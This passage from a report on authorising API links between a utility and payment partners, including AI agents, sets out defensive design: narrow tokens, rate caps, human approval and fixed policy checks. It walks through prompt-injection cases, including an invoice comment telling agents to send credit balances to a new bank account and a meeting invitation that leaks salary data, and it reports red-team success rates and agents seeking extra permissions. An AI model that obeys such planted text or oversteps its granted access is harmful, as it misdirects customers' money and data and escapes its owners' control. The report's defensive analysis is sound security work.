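All these methods assume that the payment company controls its own computers. An intruder who copies both the token and the private key from an ordinary disk can use them anywhere. A hardware module prevents the copying, but an intruder who controls the machine can still use the module to sign while the machine is online.

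The intruder may even be able to create DPoP proofs for later use. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who creates proofs with future dates on a work computer and takes them to another machine, bypassing the bank's audit controls. A server can prevent this by requiring each proof to contain a recent, unpredictable value chosen by the server.

Tying tokens to a key might not have protected Klue's customers, because the intruder's code could perhaps have used Klue's keys from inside the integration service. It would, however, have made the theft harder to continue after Klue removed the code.

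These methods also cannot stop a misbehaving agent. If the payment company's agent edits customers' account details to clear a backlog, every request still comes from the right computer with a valid signature. The token's permissions determine whether the request should succeed.

### Why utilities are slow to adopt these methods

Some billing systems are older than the standards. Dayton's dates from 1998, fourteen years before OAuth 2.0 and twenty-two years before the standard for using mutual TLS with it. But age can't be the whole explanation, because utilities have also been slow to adopt secure methods that have long existed.

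The best evidence concerns operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as pumping and water treatment. In February 2026, CISA published a guide, subtitled "Why Johnny Can't Authenticate", on why operators don't secure the messages between these devices. CISA interviewed operators for the guide, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases "Barriers to Secure OT Communication" Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). MeriTalk quotes CISA as saying secure versions of the protocols have been available for over two decades.

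Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* lists cost and the fear of outages among the main reasons. Both probably apply to billing links too, though less strongly, since a failed payment link doesn't stop the water. A static key may have worked for ten years without visible trouble, while replacing it with a certificate costs money and means that payments can fail when the certificate expires. Official buying advice for control systems, published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, recommends products that give an obvious warning when a certificate expires but keep critical processes running. A utility could ask for the same in its payment software, but only for a short grace period, because letting an expired certificate work indefinitely would defeat the purpose of having it expire.

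Operators who can't afford to replace old equipment sometimes "wrap" it by putting a gateway in front that authenticates callers and encrypts the traffic. A utility could do the same with its billing system. The gateway would handle mutual TLS and tokens, then pass approved requests to the old system in a format it accepts. The gateway would reject the intruder's copied token. But wrapping doesn't protect traffic between the gateway and the old system, so an intruder already inside the utility's network might face only the old password.

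Both ends of a link also have to change. A payment company that serves a dozen utilities may keep supporting static keys as long as one utility needs them. Official advice on stolen tokens is written for other organisations. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) contains draft recommendations for government agencies and cloud providers, prepared for NIST in coordination with CISA.

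A utility can change most easily when it buys a new system, as Dayton is doing. It could require bidders to show that their software meets FAPI 2.0. Tests and certification for the final version have been available since July 2025, according to the OpenID Foundation's *FAPI 2.0 Security Profile and FAPI 2.0 Message Signing* (2025). The contract should also set a date for switching off the old keys, because until then an intruder who copies one can use the old login instead of the new one.

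## How narrowly can a link's permissions be drawn?

A utility can narrow a link's permissions so that a stolen credential exposes a few hundred records instead of 200,000 and can't issue refunds. This requires combining several restrictions, because each one leaves gaps that another has to cover.

Suppose again that the utility gives the payment company the same role as its call-centre staff, so the company's token also covers refunds and changes of address. Proving that a request comes from the payment company does not narrow that access.

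### Separate identities for reading and writing

The utility can start by giving the payment company two identities with separate keys, one to read balances for the customer app and the other to post payments at night. A posting needs only an account number, an amount and a reference, so the second identity doesn't need read access. An intruder who steals the reading key can't change an account. The posting key would let them record false payments, which the daily comparison with the bank deposit should reveal, but not copy any balances.

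The split also lets the payment company choose which key each of its programs gets. If it adds an agent to answer questions about disputed payments, the agent needs only the reading key, and the old posting program can keep the other key.

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft engineers do something similar with the agents that help run the company's cloud network. The agents can read data about network devices but can't change the devices. To get a device changed, an agent passes the job to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that people have already written, reviewed and tested. The agent can't create a new playbook, though it can still pick the wrong one.

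### Narrower tokens

Scopes let the utility limit one token to reading balances and another to posting payments. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend giving each token only the privileges needed for its use, which the API server then checks on every request.

A scope usually specifies what the caller may do but not where. If the utility's billing and metering servers both accept tokens from the same authorisation server, a token with a general "read" scope might work at both. In *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig describe a remedy in which the client names the service it wants to use and the authorisation server issues a token valid only there. They discourage tokens for several services, because any service that receives such a bearer token can use it at the others. Where several cities share a vendor's billing platform, the service identifier should include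 the city, so that one city's token cannot be used on another's accounts.

Even "post payment" is a broad permission, since it covers any amount on any account. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell's *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* replaces the short scope name with a structured description that can list the permitted actions, the kinds of data, the service and a particular account. An API's designers can add other fields, such as amount, currency and payee. In one example, a customer consents to a transfer of €123.50 to a named merchant, and the authorisation server and API server together enforce those exact terms.

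Careless designers can grant more access than they intend, because the format combines everything within one description. A request to read and write contacts and photos therefore covers all four combinations. A client that should only read contacts and write photos has to send two descriptions. The authorisation server must reject any description with an unknown type, an unknown field or a missing required field, which prevents a misspelt limit from being ignored.

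Structured permissions also work when no customer is present, as in the nightly posting job. The authorisation server then compares the request with the policy the utility has set for that client. The utility could allow the job to post payments of up to $2,000 each and refuse a token for anything else.

A narrow access token does little to limit a partner's access if the refresh token issued with it is broad. Parecki (2026) describes servers that issue an access token for one operation along with a refresh token that covers a range of operations, so that the client can obtain more access later. The utility should therefore assess everything a partner can obtain without further approval, not just what its current access token allows.

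Restrictions can also get lost between systems. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person, Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the credential gives the agent general permission to send mail, so the mail server would accept it and deliver anything to anyone. The same could happen if the utility specified "payments up to $2,000" in its contract and authorisation server, but an old billing system behind the server could check only for permission to post. The utility would then have to enforce the limit at a gateway in front of the old system. A simple test is to send a payment of $2,001 and see whether it fails.

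### Which customers, and which details

Whatever the token format, the API server still has to check that each request is allowed to access the specific account requested (an object-level check). When a customer uses the app, the server has to compare the customer named in the token with the account's owner. The nightly job doesn't act for a particular customer, so the server needs a list of the accounts the job may access.

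Per-customer consent can supply that list. If 60,000 of the utility's 200,000 customers have signed up with the payment company, the utility can refuse any request about the other 140,000. Customers who leave the payment company come off the list. Consent doesn't protect the 60,000 from a theft at the payment company, though, because an intruder could take all their tokens at once, as happened at Drift.

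The utility can also send less data about each customer. A payment page needs the amount due and the due date, but not the phone number, the payment history or the notes, where a technician may have pasted a password. WSO2's *OWASP API Security Top 10*, a software vendor's guide for developers, lists control over access to individual fields separately from control over access to records, and a server can enforce one but not the other. Removing fields is probably the easiest restriction to apply, because it needs no new standard and the payment company may not notice.

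### How many records can a credential expose?

A simple formula gives the number of records that an intruder can read with one credential:

E = min(N, r × t)

N is the number of records the credential gives access to, r is the number of requests the server allows each second, and t is the number of seconds until the credential stops working. Each reply contains one record, so the intruder can read either N or r × t records, whichever is smaller.

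| Requests per second (r) | Time until the credential stops working (t) | Records exposed (E), if N = 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | No cut-off | 200,000, after about 67 minutes |
| 50 | 5 minutes | 15,000 |
| 1 | 1 day | 86,400 |
| 1 | 5 minutes | 300 |

Limiting a credential's request rate and cutting it off quickly is much more effective than doing only one of them. By the same formula, narrowing the credential's access sometimes has no effect. At 50 requests a second with a five-minute cut-off, reducing N from 200,000 to 60,000 changes nothing, because the intruder can take only 15,000 records before the cut-off. If nobody notices the theft for a day, the same reduction protects the records of 140,000 customers.

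The formula assumes that time is counted from the first misuse, not from when someone notices it. Access must actually end at the cut-off, so a five-minute access token doesn't count if the intruder can renew it. The formula also assumes that the intruder reads at full speed, never requests the same record twice and holds only one credential. The limit has to apply to the credential as a whole, because an intruder who can open 50 connections with a limit of one request a second on each can still make 50 requests a second.

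The assumption most likely to fail is that each reply contains only one record. If a reply can list 100 accounts, 300 requests can return 30,000 records. The utility therefore has to limit the length of lists as well as the number of requests, or count records instead of requests. A limit on requests gives almost no protection if the link allows bulk transfers like Green Button's.

E also counts every record equally, although three hundred names with balances are less damaging than one password for the document archive. It doesn't cover false payments or refunds. To limit those, the utility needs to cap the value of each transaction, and also the daily total so that an agent can't issue a thousand small refunds.

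Several programs that share a job can together exceed such caps even if each stays within its own limit. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that delegates the purchase of one item to two others, each with permission to buy one, and together they buy two. A retry can also cause a duplicate purchase if the first attempt succeeded but the reply was lost. They propose keeping one shared count, reserving part of it in a single step before each action, and giving every action an identifier that stays the same on a retry. For the utility, all the payment company's agents would draw on the same daily refund total, and a repeated refund request would carry the same number as the original.

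No existing method fully controls what a caller can infer by combining permitted records. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanism against seven requirements, and this was the only one that none of them met more than partially. A cap of 300 records limits how many households an intruder can learn about, but not how much the intruder can infer about each one.

### A second approval for what nobody can undo

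The utility can reverse a mistaken payment posting the next morning, but it can't easily recover a refund sent to a stranger's bank account. Zhou and Zhang point out that cancelling an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted, and nobody can recall information that has reached its recipient. The utility can require a person to approve refunds and similar actions before they happen.

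Malik and colleagues describe three levels of permission at Microsoft. Routine reading needs only a standing role. Configuration changes need extra rights that last at most eight hours, and agents can obtain such changes only through a playbook. Each operation that changes a live system needs approval from several people, and an agent can't start the approval process. This last rule seems worth copying, because an agent that can request approval can send many requests and word each one persuasively.

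Surapani and colleagues argue that asking a person "Allow this action?" is nearly useless, because they can't see what they are authorising. A useful request shows the operation, the recipient, the amount, the data involved and the sources that led the agent to propose it. The utility's clerk might then see that a note attached to a payment led the agent to propose a $900 refund to a new bank account, and refuse the refund.

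A person can't approve every balance lookup, though, so a second approval is no answer to copying. The caps have to deal with that.

### Why the check belongs outside the model

If these limits are written only into an agent's instructions, the agent has to enforce them on itself. A model may follow its instructions nearly always, but an attacker can keep trying until it doesn't, and the model leaves no reliable record of why it allowed something. Surapani and colleagues accept that training makes models propose fewer forbidden actions, but still want a separate component, called a policy enforcement point, to decide what is allowed. This component applies fixed rules, so the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer.

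Letting a model write the rules from a description of the task reintroduces the problem, because hidden text that can mislead the model about the task can also mislead it into writing a rule that permits too much.

Surapani and colleagues trace one attack to show how a fixed check works. A user asks an agent to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a hidden request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The agent follows the request and tries to open the salary system, then to send an email. The check blocks the first action because the task covers only the calendar, and the second because the user gave no permission to send anything, so it doesn't have to recognise the hidden text as an attack.

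The location of a check affects the information available to it. Developers can place it next to the model, in the software that runs the agent, around each tool, at a gateway, in the operating system, or at the service that holds the data. A check near the model has access to the task and the text that influenced the agent, but another program may be able to bypass it. Nothing can bypass a check at the service, but that check may receive only a valid token and a well-formed request. In the salary example, a check at the mail server would have to block every email to outsiders or let this one through.

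The two ends of a link belong to different organisations. Only the payment company can see why its agent wants to read an account, so the utility should enforce the limits that don't depend on the reason, such as which accounts, which fields, how many and how much. The utility should ask the payment company to check the reason, but set its own limits on the assumption that this check might fail.

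### How well have such checks performed?

Some of the best evidence comes from Vault, an online challenge run by APort in which members of the public tried to persuade an AI banking agent to transfer money. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that 74.6% of attempts succeeded under a permissive policy, and none succeeded under a policy with no permissions and a spending limit of $0. The second result was inevitable, because that policy allowed no spending. But participants did convince the model in several sessions that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, and this made no difference where the policy forbade the transfer.

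*APort Vault* (2026) tested a more useful policy that lets the agent keep working. It replayed 4,371 human-written attacks against 14 models, with and without a fixed check on each payment. Transfers that the policy didn't permit went through in 140 of 76,842 trials without the check (about one in 550) and in none of 69,297 with it. Many of the attacks came from the same sessions, so the statistics alone can't rule out a failure rate of up to 0.38% with the check. A better reason to trust the check is that it compares the recipient with a list that persuasion doesn't change.

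The check stopped very little else. It refused 187 of the 25,640 transfer calls it evaluated, 148 of them because of the recipient, and 25,370 payments went through. Most of the requests the attackers elicited named an approved recipient, so the policy allowed them. At the utility, a similar check would stop a refund to an unknown bank account but not an undeserved refund to a real customer. *KedgeFlow* (2026) found the same limit in twelve scripted tests of a system that ties each permission to one exact action. When the testers deliberately made the policy too permissive, a harmful action received valid permission and went ahead.

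Malik and colleagues, whose system runs at Microsoft, have the most experience of real use. The system checks each request at five levels: whether the caller belongs on the platform, which tool it may use, which function of that tool, which values it may enter, and under what circumstances. A rule at the last level might allow an action only during an active incident and on at most ten devices. Over eight months, with more than 20 agents making about 450 requests a day, they recorded no unauthorised changes and blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra permissions. The average check took 3.2 milliseconds. Surapani and colleagues had worried that checks which reason about an agent's whole task might take tens or hundreds of milliseconds, and Microsoft's simpler rules seem to avoid much of that delay.

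These results are encouraging, but they come from the system's own designers, who could count only the attempts they detected. The designers also chose not to let agents change devices directly, which is a large part of why there were no unauthorised changes. The agents, tools and staff all belonged to one company, which could fix a bad rule without negotiating with anyone. The lesson that applies best to a billing link is that permissions need to limit the values in a request. Malik and colleagues found that an agent with permission to query devices, and no limit on which ones, could list the entire network. A payment company with the same kind of permission to query balances could list all the utility's customers.

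The evidence is weaker for links between organisations. Surapani and colleagues applied their seven requirements to three configurations but ran no experiment. The configuration in which an agent in one organisation hands work to an agent in another met none of the requirements. They assembled that case from published protocols because they found no documented example. It also assumes that the two sides share no identity system, whereas the payment company gets its tokens from the utility, so the utility starts from a better position.

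### Permissions that an agent acquires along the way

An agent may also obtain new permissions through an allowed request. For example, the utility's API might let a partner create a key for testing that has wider access than the key used to create it. The agent's request would pass every check and give it more access than anyone intended.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, propose that a trusted broker receive any new key, account or rented computer and withhold it from the agent. The broker asks the provider what the resource can do, adds this to what the agent can already do, and releases the resource only if the total stays within the task's limits. It counts capabilities because spending is a poor measure of them. Four free accounts add access at no cost, and a refund for a purchased service may not cancel the credential that came with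 it.

In tests with prepared cases, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a further test with software containers (isolated environments for running programs), it let both harmless cases finish and prevented every unauthorised start in the 16 unsafe ones. A full sequence typically took about two milliseconds. But the tests ran on one local machine, with no AI model choosing the actions and no real provider. Zhu and Wang also proved that the design has certain safety properties if every request passes through the broker. An agent that finds a working key in a file doesn't need the broker, so the proof doesn't cover the kind of access that OpenAI's models gained to four other services.

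For now, it would be simpler for the utility to remove every partner's permission to create keys and have its own staff issue them.

### What narrow permissions cost

Tight limits sometimes block legitimate work. At Microsoft, 0.3% of legitimate operations were refused. At 450 requests a day, that rate would mean one or two refusals. Tightening an old link may block more at first, because nobody remembers everything the link does. For example, the payment company's software might read postal addresses once a year to send tax receipts, and a utility that removed the address field in March would not discover the problem until January. It is safer to log which permissions the partner uses over a full billing year, or at least to record what a new rule would refuse before enforcing it. But the broad access stays open in the meantime, so the utility should remove dangerous permissions, such as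 issuing refunds, straight away.

Rate limits can also block customers' legitimate requests. One balance lookup a second may be enough in the middle of the month but far too few on the evening before bills are due. The utility could set a generous overall limit for the app, where each customer's token can access only one account, and keep the strict limit for any credential that can access every account. This works only if the server enforces each token's restriction to its own account.

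Someone has to write and maintain the rules. Malik and colleagues cut the typical time for a policy change from 5.3 days to 0.8 by letting the team that owned each tool write its own rules, but they caution that this assumes every team knows enough about security. A small utility may have no such team and depend on its billing vendor. Structured permissions also add work between partners. Zehavi (2026) notes in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* that clients currently learn the format of these permissions through separate agreements, and proposes a standard way to look it up. Until such a standard exists, a payment company might have to learn a separate format for each utility it serves. There is also no standard way to tell whether one structured request would grant more access than another, so each utility has to program that comparison for its own API.

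People tire of approving requests. A clerk who sees 15 refund requests a day may read them, but at 400 a day will probably approve them without reading. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests also lead people to grant broad standing approvals, which defeats the purpose of requiring approval. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval for as long as its conditions hold, and grouping related actions under one clearly limited request. For example, after a water main bursts, a manager might approve refunds of up to $25 each for 300 named households, valid for a week. The server can then pay those refunds without further approval, and refuse a refund of $26 or one to a household that isn't on the list.

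Partners often ask for broad access so that they don't have to come back for more. This is a reasonable wish, especially for an agent whose steps nobody can list in advance, and a utility that wants to start taking payments next month will be tempted to agree. A useful approach, from Zhou and Zhang, is to compare different ways of doing the job before deciding what access it needs. For example, the payment company might say that it needs the whole customer file to match payments that arrive without an account number. That is true if it does the matching itself, but the utility could instead offer a lookup that takes a name and an amount and returns one matching account number or nothing. The payment company could still match most payments, and the customer file would stay at the utility.

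## What changes when the caller is itself an AI agent?

Partners have the most reason to ask for broad access when they put an AI agent on a link. The agent has genuine credentials, so the utility can identify it correctly but may not know whose instructions it is following.

Otsuka and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to two assumptions in OAuth: that a person is there to consent when a program gets access, and that authority passes only once, from that person to one client that calls one service. An agent can break both. Suppose a customer of the hypothetical utility clicks "agree" in March to let the payment company's app pay her water bills. In July, while she is asleep, the payment company's agent decides a charge looks wrong, disputes it, and hands the paperwork to another company's agent. She agreed only to payments, and has never heard of the other company.

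OAuth can work without a person present, as it does for the nightly posting job. But the staff who set up that job's access knew what the program would do, whereas nobody setting up an agent's access knows what it will decide months later.

### Two poor substitutes for delegation

According to Otsuka and colleagues, using OAuth unchanged for agents leads to one of two workarounds, and both destroy accountability.

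One option is for the agent to present the customer's own token. The utility then treats every request as hers. It can't block the agent without also blocking her, and the agent can do anything her token allows. If the agent changes her billing address, the log records that she changed it, and she would struggle to prove otherwise.

The other workaround is a static key that belongs to the payment company and covers all 200,000 accounts. The log records the company but no customer, so the utility can't tell whether any customer wanted the request. Neither workaround requires the utility to change anything, which probably explains their appeal.

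Agents that serve a group are harder still. South points out that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by several people with different permissions. If the payment company's accounts team uses one agent in a group chat, and only the manager may see customers' bank details, the agent needs the manager's permissions to answer her but must not use them to answer anyone else.

### An instruction in an invoice

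Suppose the utility prints a sewer-repair firm's charges on its water bills, much as Pennsylvania's power utilities print energy suppliers' charges. The electronic invoice has a comment field that the repair firm fills in. An intruder at the repair firm uses this field to add a fake notice from the utility, with instructions to send credit balances to a new bank account. The utility passes the invoice on in the correct format, and the payment company's agent reads the comment while working out what a customer owes.

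An ordinary program would store the comment, but the agent may follow it, because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the invoice as the same kind of text. This prompt injection requires no stolen credential. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat it as a way to bypass authorisation, a form of the confused deputy problem in which whoever wrote the text uses the customer's authority. The intruder also doesn't need to choose a victim, because they can put the same comment on a thousand invoices and target every agent that reads one.

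### How far training and filters help

Developers train their models to ignore planted instructions, and the models have become much better at it. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) reports a test of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1,804 attacks, which the security company Gray Swan chose from public competitions because they had worked against several models. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. Against other developers' models, the lowest success rate with 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 failed mostly when operating a computer through the screen. No attack succeeded when it was calling tools, which is closest to what the payment company's agent does.

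But these were known attacks, and Anthropic cautions that a fixed collection can give a false sense of security. It also reports a harder test in which an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, 9.3% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 31 scenarios. Filters that inspect incoming text for planted instructions reduced these figures to 2.1% of attempts and 18 scenarios. The test favours the attacker, which had practised on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models and ran no risk of discovery. Even so, a filter that stops most attempts leaves many tasks open to a persistent attacker. Without filters, the attacker succeeded in only 7 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, so a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to mislead.

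OpenAI's results are similar in kind. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.77% for instructions hidden in content, compared with about 0.05% for direct attacks by a user. If attempts were independent, an attacker who hid 18 instructions would have about an even chance that at least one would succeed. Real attempts resemble one another, so the odds are probably lower, but sending another invoice costs the attacker almost nothing.

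Scores also go out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios, and gives its failure rate on Gray Swan's benchmark as 2.0% after 15 attempts. In the September system card, after Anthropic had added 670 attacks to the set, the same model's rate was 4.8%. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

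OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Commenting on 6,000 failed attempts, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that training makes these attacks much harder, but still advises against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. The failed attempts don't rule out success by someone with a better method.

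### When the model is misled anyway

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) measured how much limited permissions help once an agent has followed a planted instruction. The experiment used five small models and 128 invented scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. Each model read the planted text and chose its next request, and the same request was then sent to four versions of the service. One version accepted a broad token, and the other three accepted only the actions and records that the task needed.

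With the broad token, between 8.9% and 37.8% of the models' decisions led to a harmful action, depending on the model. With the limited permissions, none did. Of the models' 2,054 requests outside their tasks, the broad token let 1,649 through, while the limited permissions blocked them all without blocking any request that the task allowed. Tying the token to a key made no further difference, as expected when no token has been stolen.

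Larger models would probably follow fewer planted instructions, but the service refuses a forbidden request whichever model sends it. The more important limitation is that Hagverdiyev wrote each task's permissions by hand, and the attacks involved an action or a record outside those permissions. Catching a comment that only changed the amount of a permitted payment would need a different check.

After a refusal, each model made one more decision. The models continued safely in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The experiment didn't measure whether they then finished the job correctly.

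### Tokens that name the user and the agent

Token exchange replaces the two poor substitutes with a token that identifies both the customer and the agent. For the invented utility, it would work like this:

1. The payment company's agent sends the utility's authorisation server the customer's token and its own credential.
2. The server checks both. It issues a new token with the customer's identity in one field and the agent's in another, usually with narrower permissions.
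3. The agent presents the new token to the utility's API. The API server allows only what both the customer and the agent may do, and logs both names.

The utility can now block the agent without locking out the customer, and set lower limits for agents than for people. If the customer's billing address changes, she can find out whether she or the agent changed it.

A related standard, CIBA, covers cases where the customer is absent when the agent needs her consent. The agent requests permission from the authorisation server, which sends a prompt to her phone and issues the token only if she approves. This would let her decide in July whether to dispute the charge. CIBA suits occasional serious decisions, but Otsuka and colleagues doubt that it can handle agents that make many requests. South expects people to face thousands of such requests.

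Like other ways of identifying a caller, token exchange does nothing to stop prompt injection.

### One chain of three parties

An agent may pass part of its job to another agent. The usual principle is that permissions can shrink at each step but never grow. If C, A and D are the sets of things that the customer, her agent and the next agent may do, then:

D ⊆ A ⊆ C

Suppose the customer owes $62. She asks the payment company's agent to pay this month's bill by Friday if it is no more than $80. The invoice is a scanned page, so the agent asks a document company's agent to read it.

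| Party | May do at the utility | May not do |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | See her records, pay, change her address and request refunds | Touch anyone else's account |
| Payment company's agent | Read her balance and this invoice; post one payment of up to $80 before Friday | Request a refund or change her details |
| Document company's agent | Read this invoice for the next ten minutes | See her balance, pay, or pass its permission on |

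Now suppose the invoice contains the planted comment. If the document company's agent tries to register the new bank account for refunds, the utility refuses, because the agent's token only allows it to read one invoice. The agent may instead repeat the comment in its answer and mislead the payment company's agent, but that agent has no permission for refunds either. The document company's agent could still wrongly report that the customer owes $80. The payment would go through, because $80 is within the limit, and she would overpay by $18.

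The utility needs to see the whole chain to enforce it. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard for a token that carries a whole chain in a form each service can verify. Companies also name their permissions differently, so a server often can't determine whether one company's "documents" is narrower than another's "invoice read". The utility's authorisation server could issue every token in the chain, using its own permission names, but the document company would then have to register with the utility. It would be simpler for the payment company to fetch the invoice and send the document company only that file, because the document company's agent would then need no access to the utility.

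### Authorising one task at a time

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, which would prevent the $18 overpayment. OAuth's structured permissions can include an exact amount, but only if someone knows it in advance. A customer who asks an agent to pay a quarter of her credit card balance has authorised an amount that depends on what the card company later reports.

PAuth has five steps:

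1. The customer signs the text of her task, and every service involved receives it.
2. Each service uses its own language model to translate the task into a short program in a restricted language. This model has no access to outside data, so planted text can't reach it.
3. Ordinary software works out from the program which request the service should expect, including any conditions and calculations.
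4. Each service signs the values it returns, together with a record of how it obtained them. The agent can carry these values to the next service but can't alter them.
5. When a request arrives, the service compares it with the one it expected. If they differ, it asks the customer.

In one of their examples, an agent is asked to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the card balance is over $1,000. Citi signs a balance of $1,200, so Chase accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent requests $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the customer whether she wants that specific transfer. In the water example, the utility would sign the balance of $62, and the service making the payment would accept only that amount.

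Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 ordinary tasks and 634 requests that departed from them, for instance by changing the amount or skipping a condition. PAuth accepted all the ordinary tasks and stopped every altered request, at which point the customer would be asked about it. Forty-four of the ordinary tasks needed at least three requests, so the system would spare customers many individual approvals. The designers built the benchmark themselves, partly from an existing one, and real customers will phrase their tasks less neatly.

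The design also relies on the customer reading her task carefully before signing it, each service reporting its own data truthfully, and each service's model translating the task correctly. Sharma and colleagues expect most translation errors to cause an unnecessary question, because a service authorises only what it can derive from the task. Every service can also read the task text, which some customers may not like.

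PAuth fits payments much better than disputes. "Pay my bill if it is no more than $80" reduces to a calculation, but "dispute any charge that looks wrong" requires judgement, so no service can work out in advance what the agent should conclude. When a value depends on a model's reading of a file, PAuth falls back on asking the customer. It would therefore ask about an amount read from the scanned invoice, unless the utility also supplied that amount as signed data.

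### Delegation that can lapse at any moment

A token's contents stay fixed once the server has issued it. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, consider this a poor fit for agents that delegate to other agents. Nested tokens could represent the chain of delegation, but they are cumbersome and still wouldn't change with the circumstances. Ibrahim and Li propose treating delegation as a contract whose conditions the service checks on every request. For example, an employee might let an agent read her mailbox only while the agent is running inside the company's network.

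Their system keeps a graph of who has delegated what to whom. An agent's request must pass the organisation's existing access rules and have an unbroken chain of delegations from a user. Every condition must also be true at that moment, and the record must be within the permitted range. An organisation can add these checks without rewriting its existing rules. A utility, for example, could keep its rule that customers see only their own accounts and add the delegation checks for agents.

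If the customer in the example changes her mind on Wednesday, removing her delegation would stop both agents at their next request, even if their tokens hadn't expired. With ordinary tokens, the document company's agent might continue for up to ten minutes, and the payment company's agent until Friday.

Ibrahim and Li support the design with mathematical proofs and speed tests on large synthetic sets of rules. The design may be harder to use between organisations, because somebody has to keep the graph up to date. The payment company would have to tell the utility each time its agent delegated a job, and might not want to reveal its suppliers.

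### The Model Context Protocol's rules of July 2026

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI models to tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP development kits, which indicates wide interest but doesn't show how many links between organisations use the protocol. If the utility ran an MCP server, the payment company's agent could use "read balance" and "post payment" as tools.

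Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth 2.1. In outline:

1. The agent's software contacts the MCP server without a token. The server refuses, and indicates which authorisation server to use and preferably which permissions the request needs.
2. The software records that authorisation server's identity and requests a token for this particular MCP server.
3. The user approves in a browser. If the reply names the authorisation server that sent it, the software checks the name against its record. This prevents an attacker who controls one authorisation server from tricking the software into handing over a code from another.
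4. The MCP server accepts the token only if it is the intended recipient.
5. If the agent later needs more access, the server names the missing permissions and the software can request them.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) sets the most useful rule for chains, which is that an MCP server must not pass on a token it has received. To get data from another service, the server must obtain a separate token from that service's authorisation server. A payment company that ran its own MCP server therefore couldn't send the utility the token it received from a customer's agent. But the rule doesn't require the separate token to name the customer or the agent, so the utility might be able to identify only the payment company.

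In June 2025, the protocol already required each token to be for one named server (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that oversees MCP, highlights two July changes: the check on the authorisation server's identity, and a stronger rule that credentials work only with the authorisation server that issued them. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also lists the removal of sessions from the protocol.

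The MCP specification lets developers decide whether to require authorisation, and it recommends short-lived tokens without requiring them. MCP uses bearer tokens rather than tokens tied to a key. When an agent's software requests extra permissions, it normally asks to keep the old ones too, so the agent's access tends to grow during a task. For example, an agent that starts by reading balances and later gets permission to post payments will then be able to do both.

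In April, Otsuka and colleagues complained that an agent connected to an MCP server could use every tool there, and that requests included no reference to the consent they relied on. Developers can now choose to address the first complaint by requiring separate permissions for separate tools. The July authorisation rules don't seem to address the second.

### Do agents need a new identity system?

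Otsuka and colleagues argue that identity for agents "must be designed from first principles", because agents differ too much from the people most identity systems serve. Anyone with the files can copy an agent, its owner can change its instructions at any time, and it has no legal standing of its own. Existing methods verify a token or certificate, but not the model or instructions behind it. One proposal they review would include a fingerprint of the model and its software version in the agent's identity, so that changing either would invalidate that identity.

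South would rather use strict, compatible profiles of existing standards. If each vendor invented its own identity system for agents, developers would have to build a new connection for each one, and every system would have its own weaknesses. South also recommends tokens that show an agent is acting for a user, instead of letting the agent impersonate the user. South accepts that current standards don't handle chains of agents or agents that serve a whole team. The two sides agree on much of what is missing, and disagree mainly about whether to extend the existing system or start again.

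The case for extending it seems stronger for most links. Otsuka and colleagues are right that a credential can't guarantee behaviour, but neither could a new kind of credential. The comment in the invoice changes what the agent does without changing the model, so the model's fingerprint would still match. In Hagverdiyev's experiment, limits on each request prevented the harm without using any information about the model. Even PAuth, whose designers think OAuth is structurally mismatched with agents, can be added to an MCP server without changing its tools.

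Otsuka and colleagues have a better case about long chains between organisations, which have no common token format or set of permission names. But new standards for chains needn't replace everything else. The most ambitious draft they review combines existing standards, although its security section still read "TODO" in April. They report that Block, a payments company, already uses workload identities with OAuth in production.

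A utility could ask the payment company to register its agent separately from the old payment program, with its own key and lower limits. OAuth already allows this. If the utility waited for an entirely new system instead, it would probably keep its static keys for years.

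## How can misuse be noticed and stopped in time?

Registering an agent separately also makes it easier to monitor, because the utility's log no longer mixes the agent's requests with those of the old payment program. Someone still has to check the log, because tight limits only slow down an intruder or a misled agent, and either can still take a lot if nobody notices for a month.

### What each side can see

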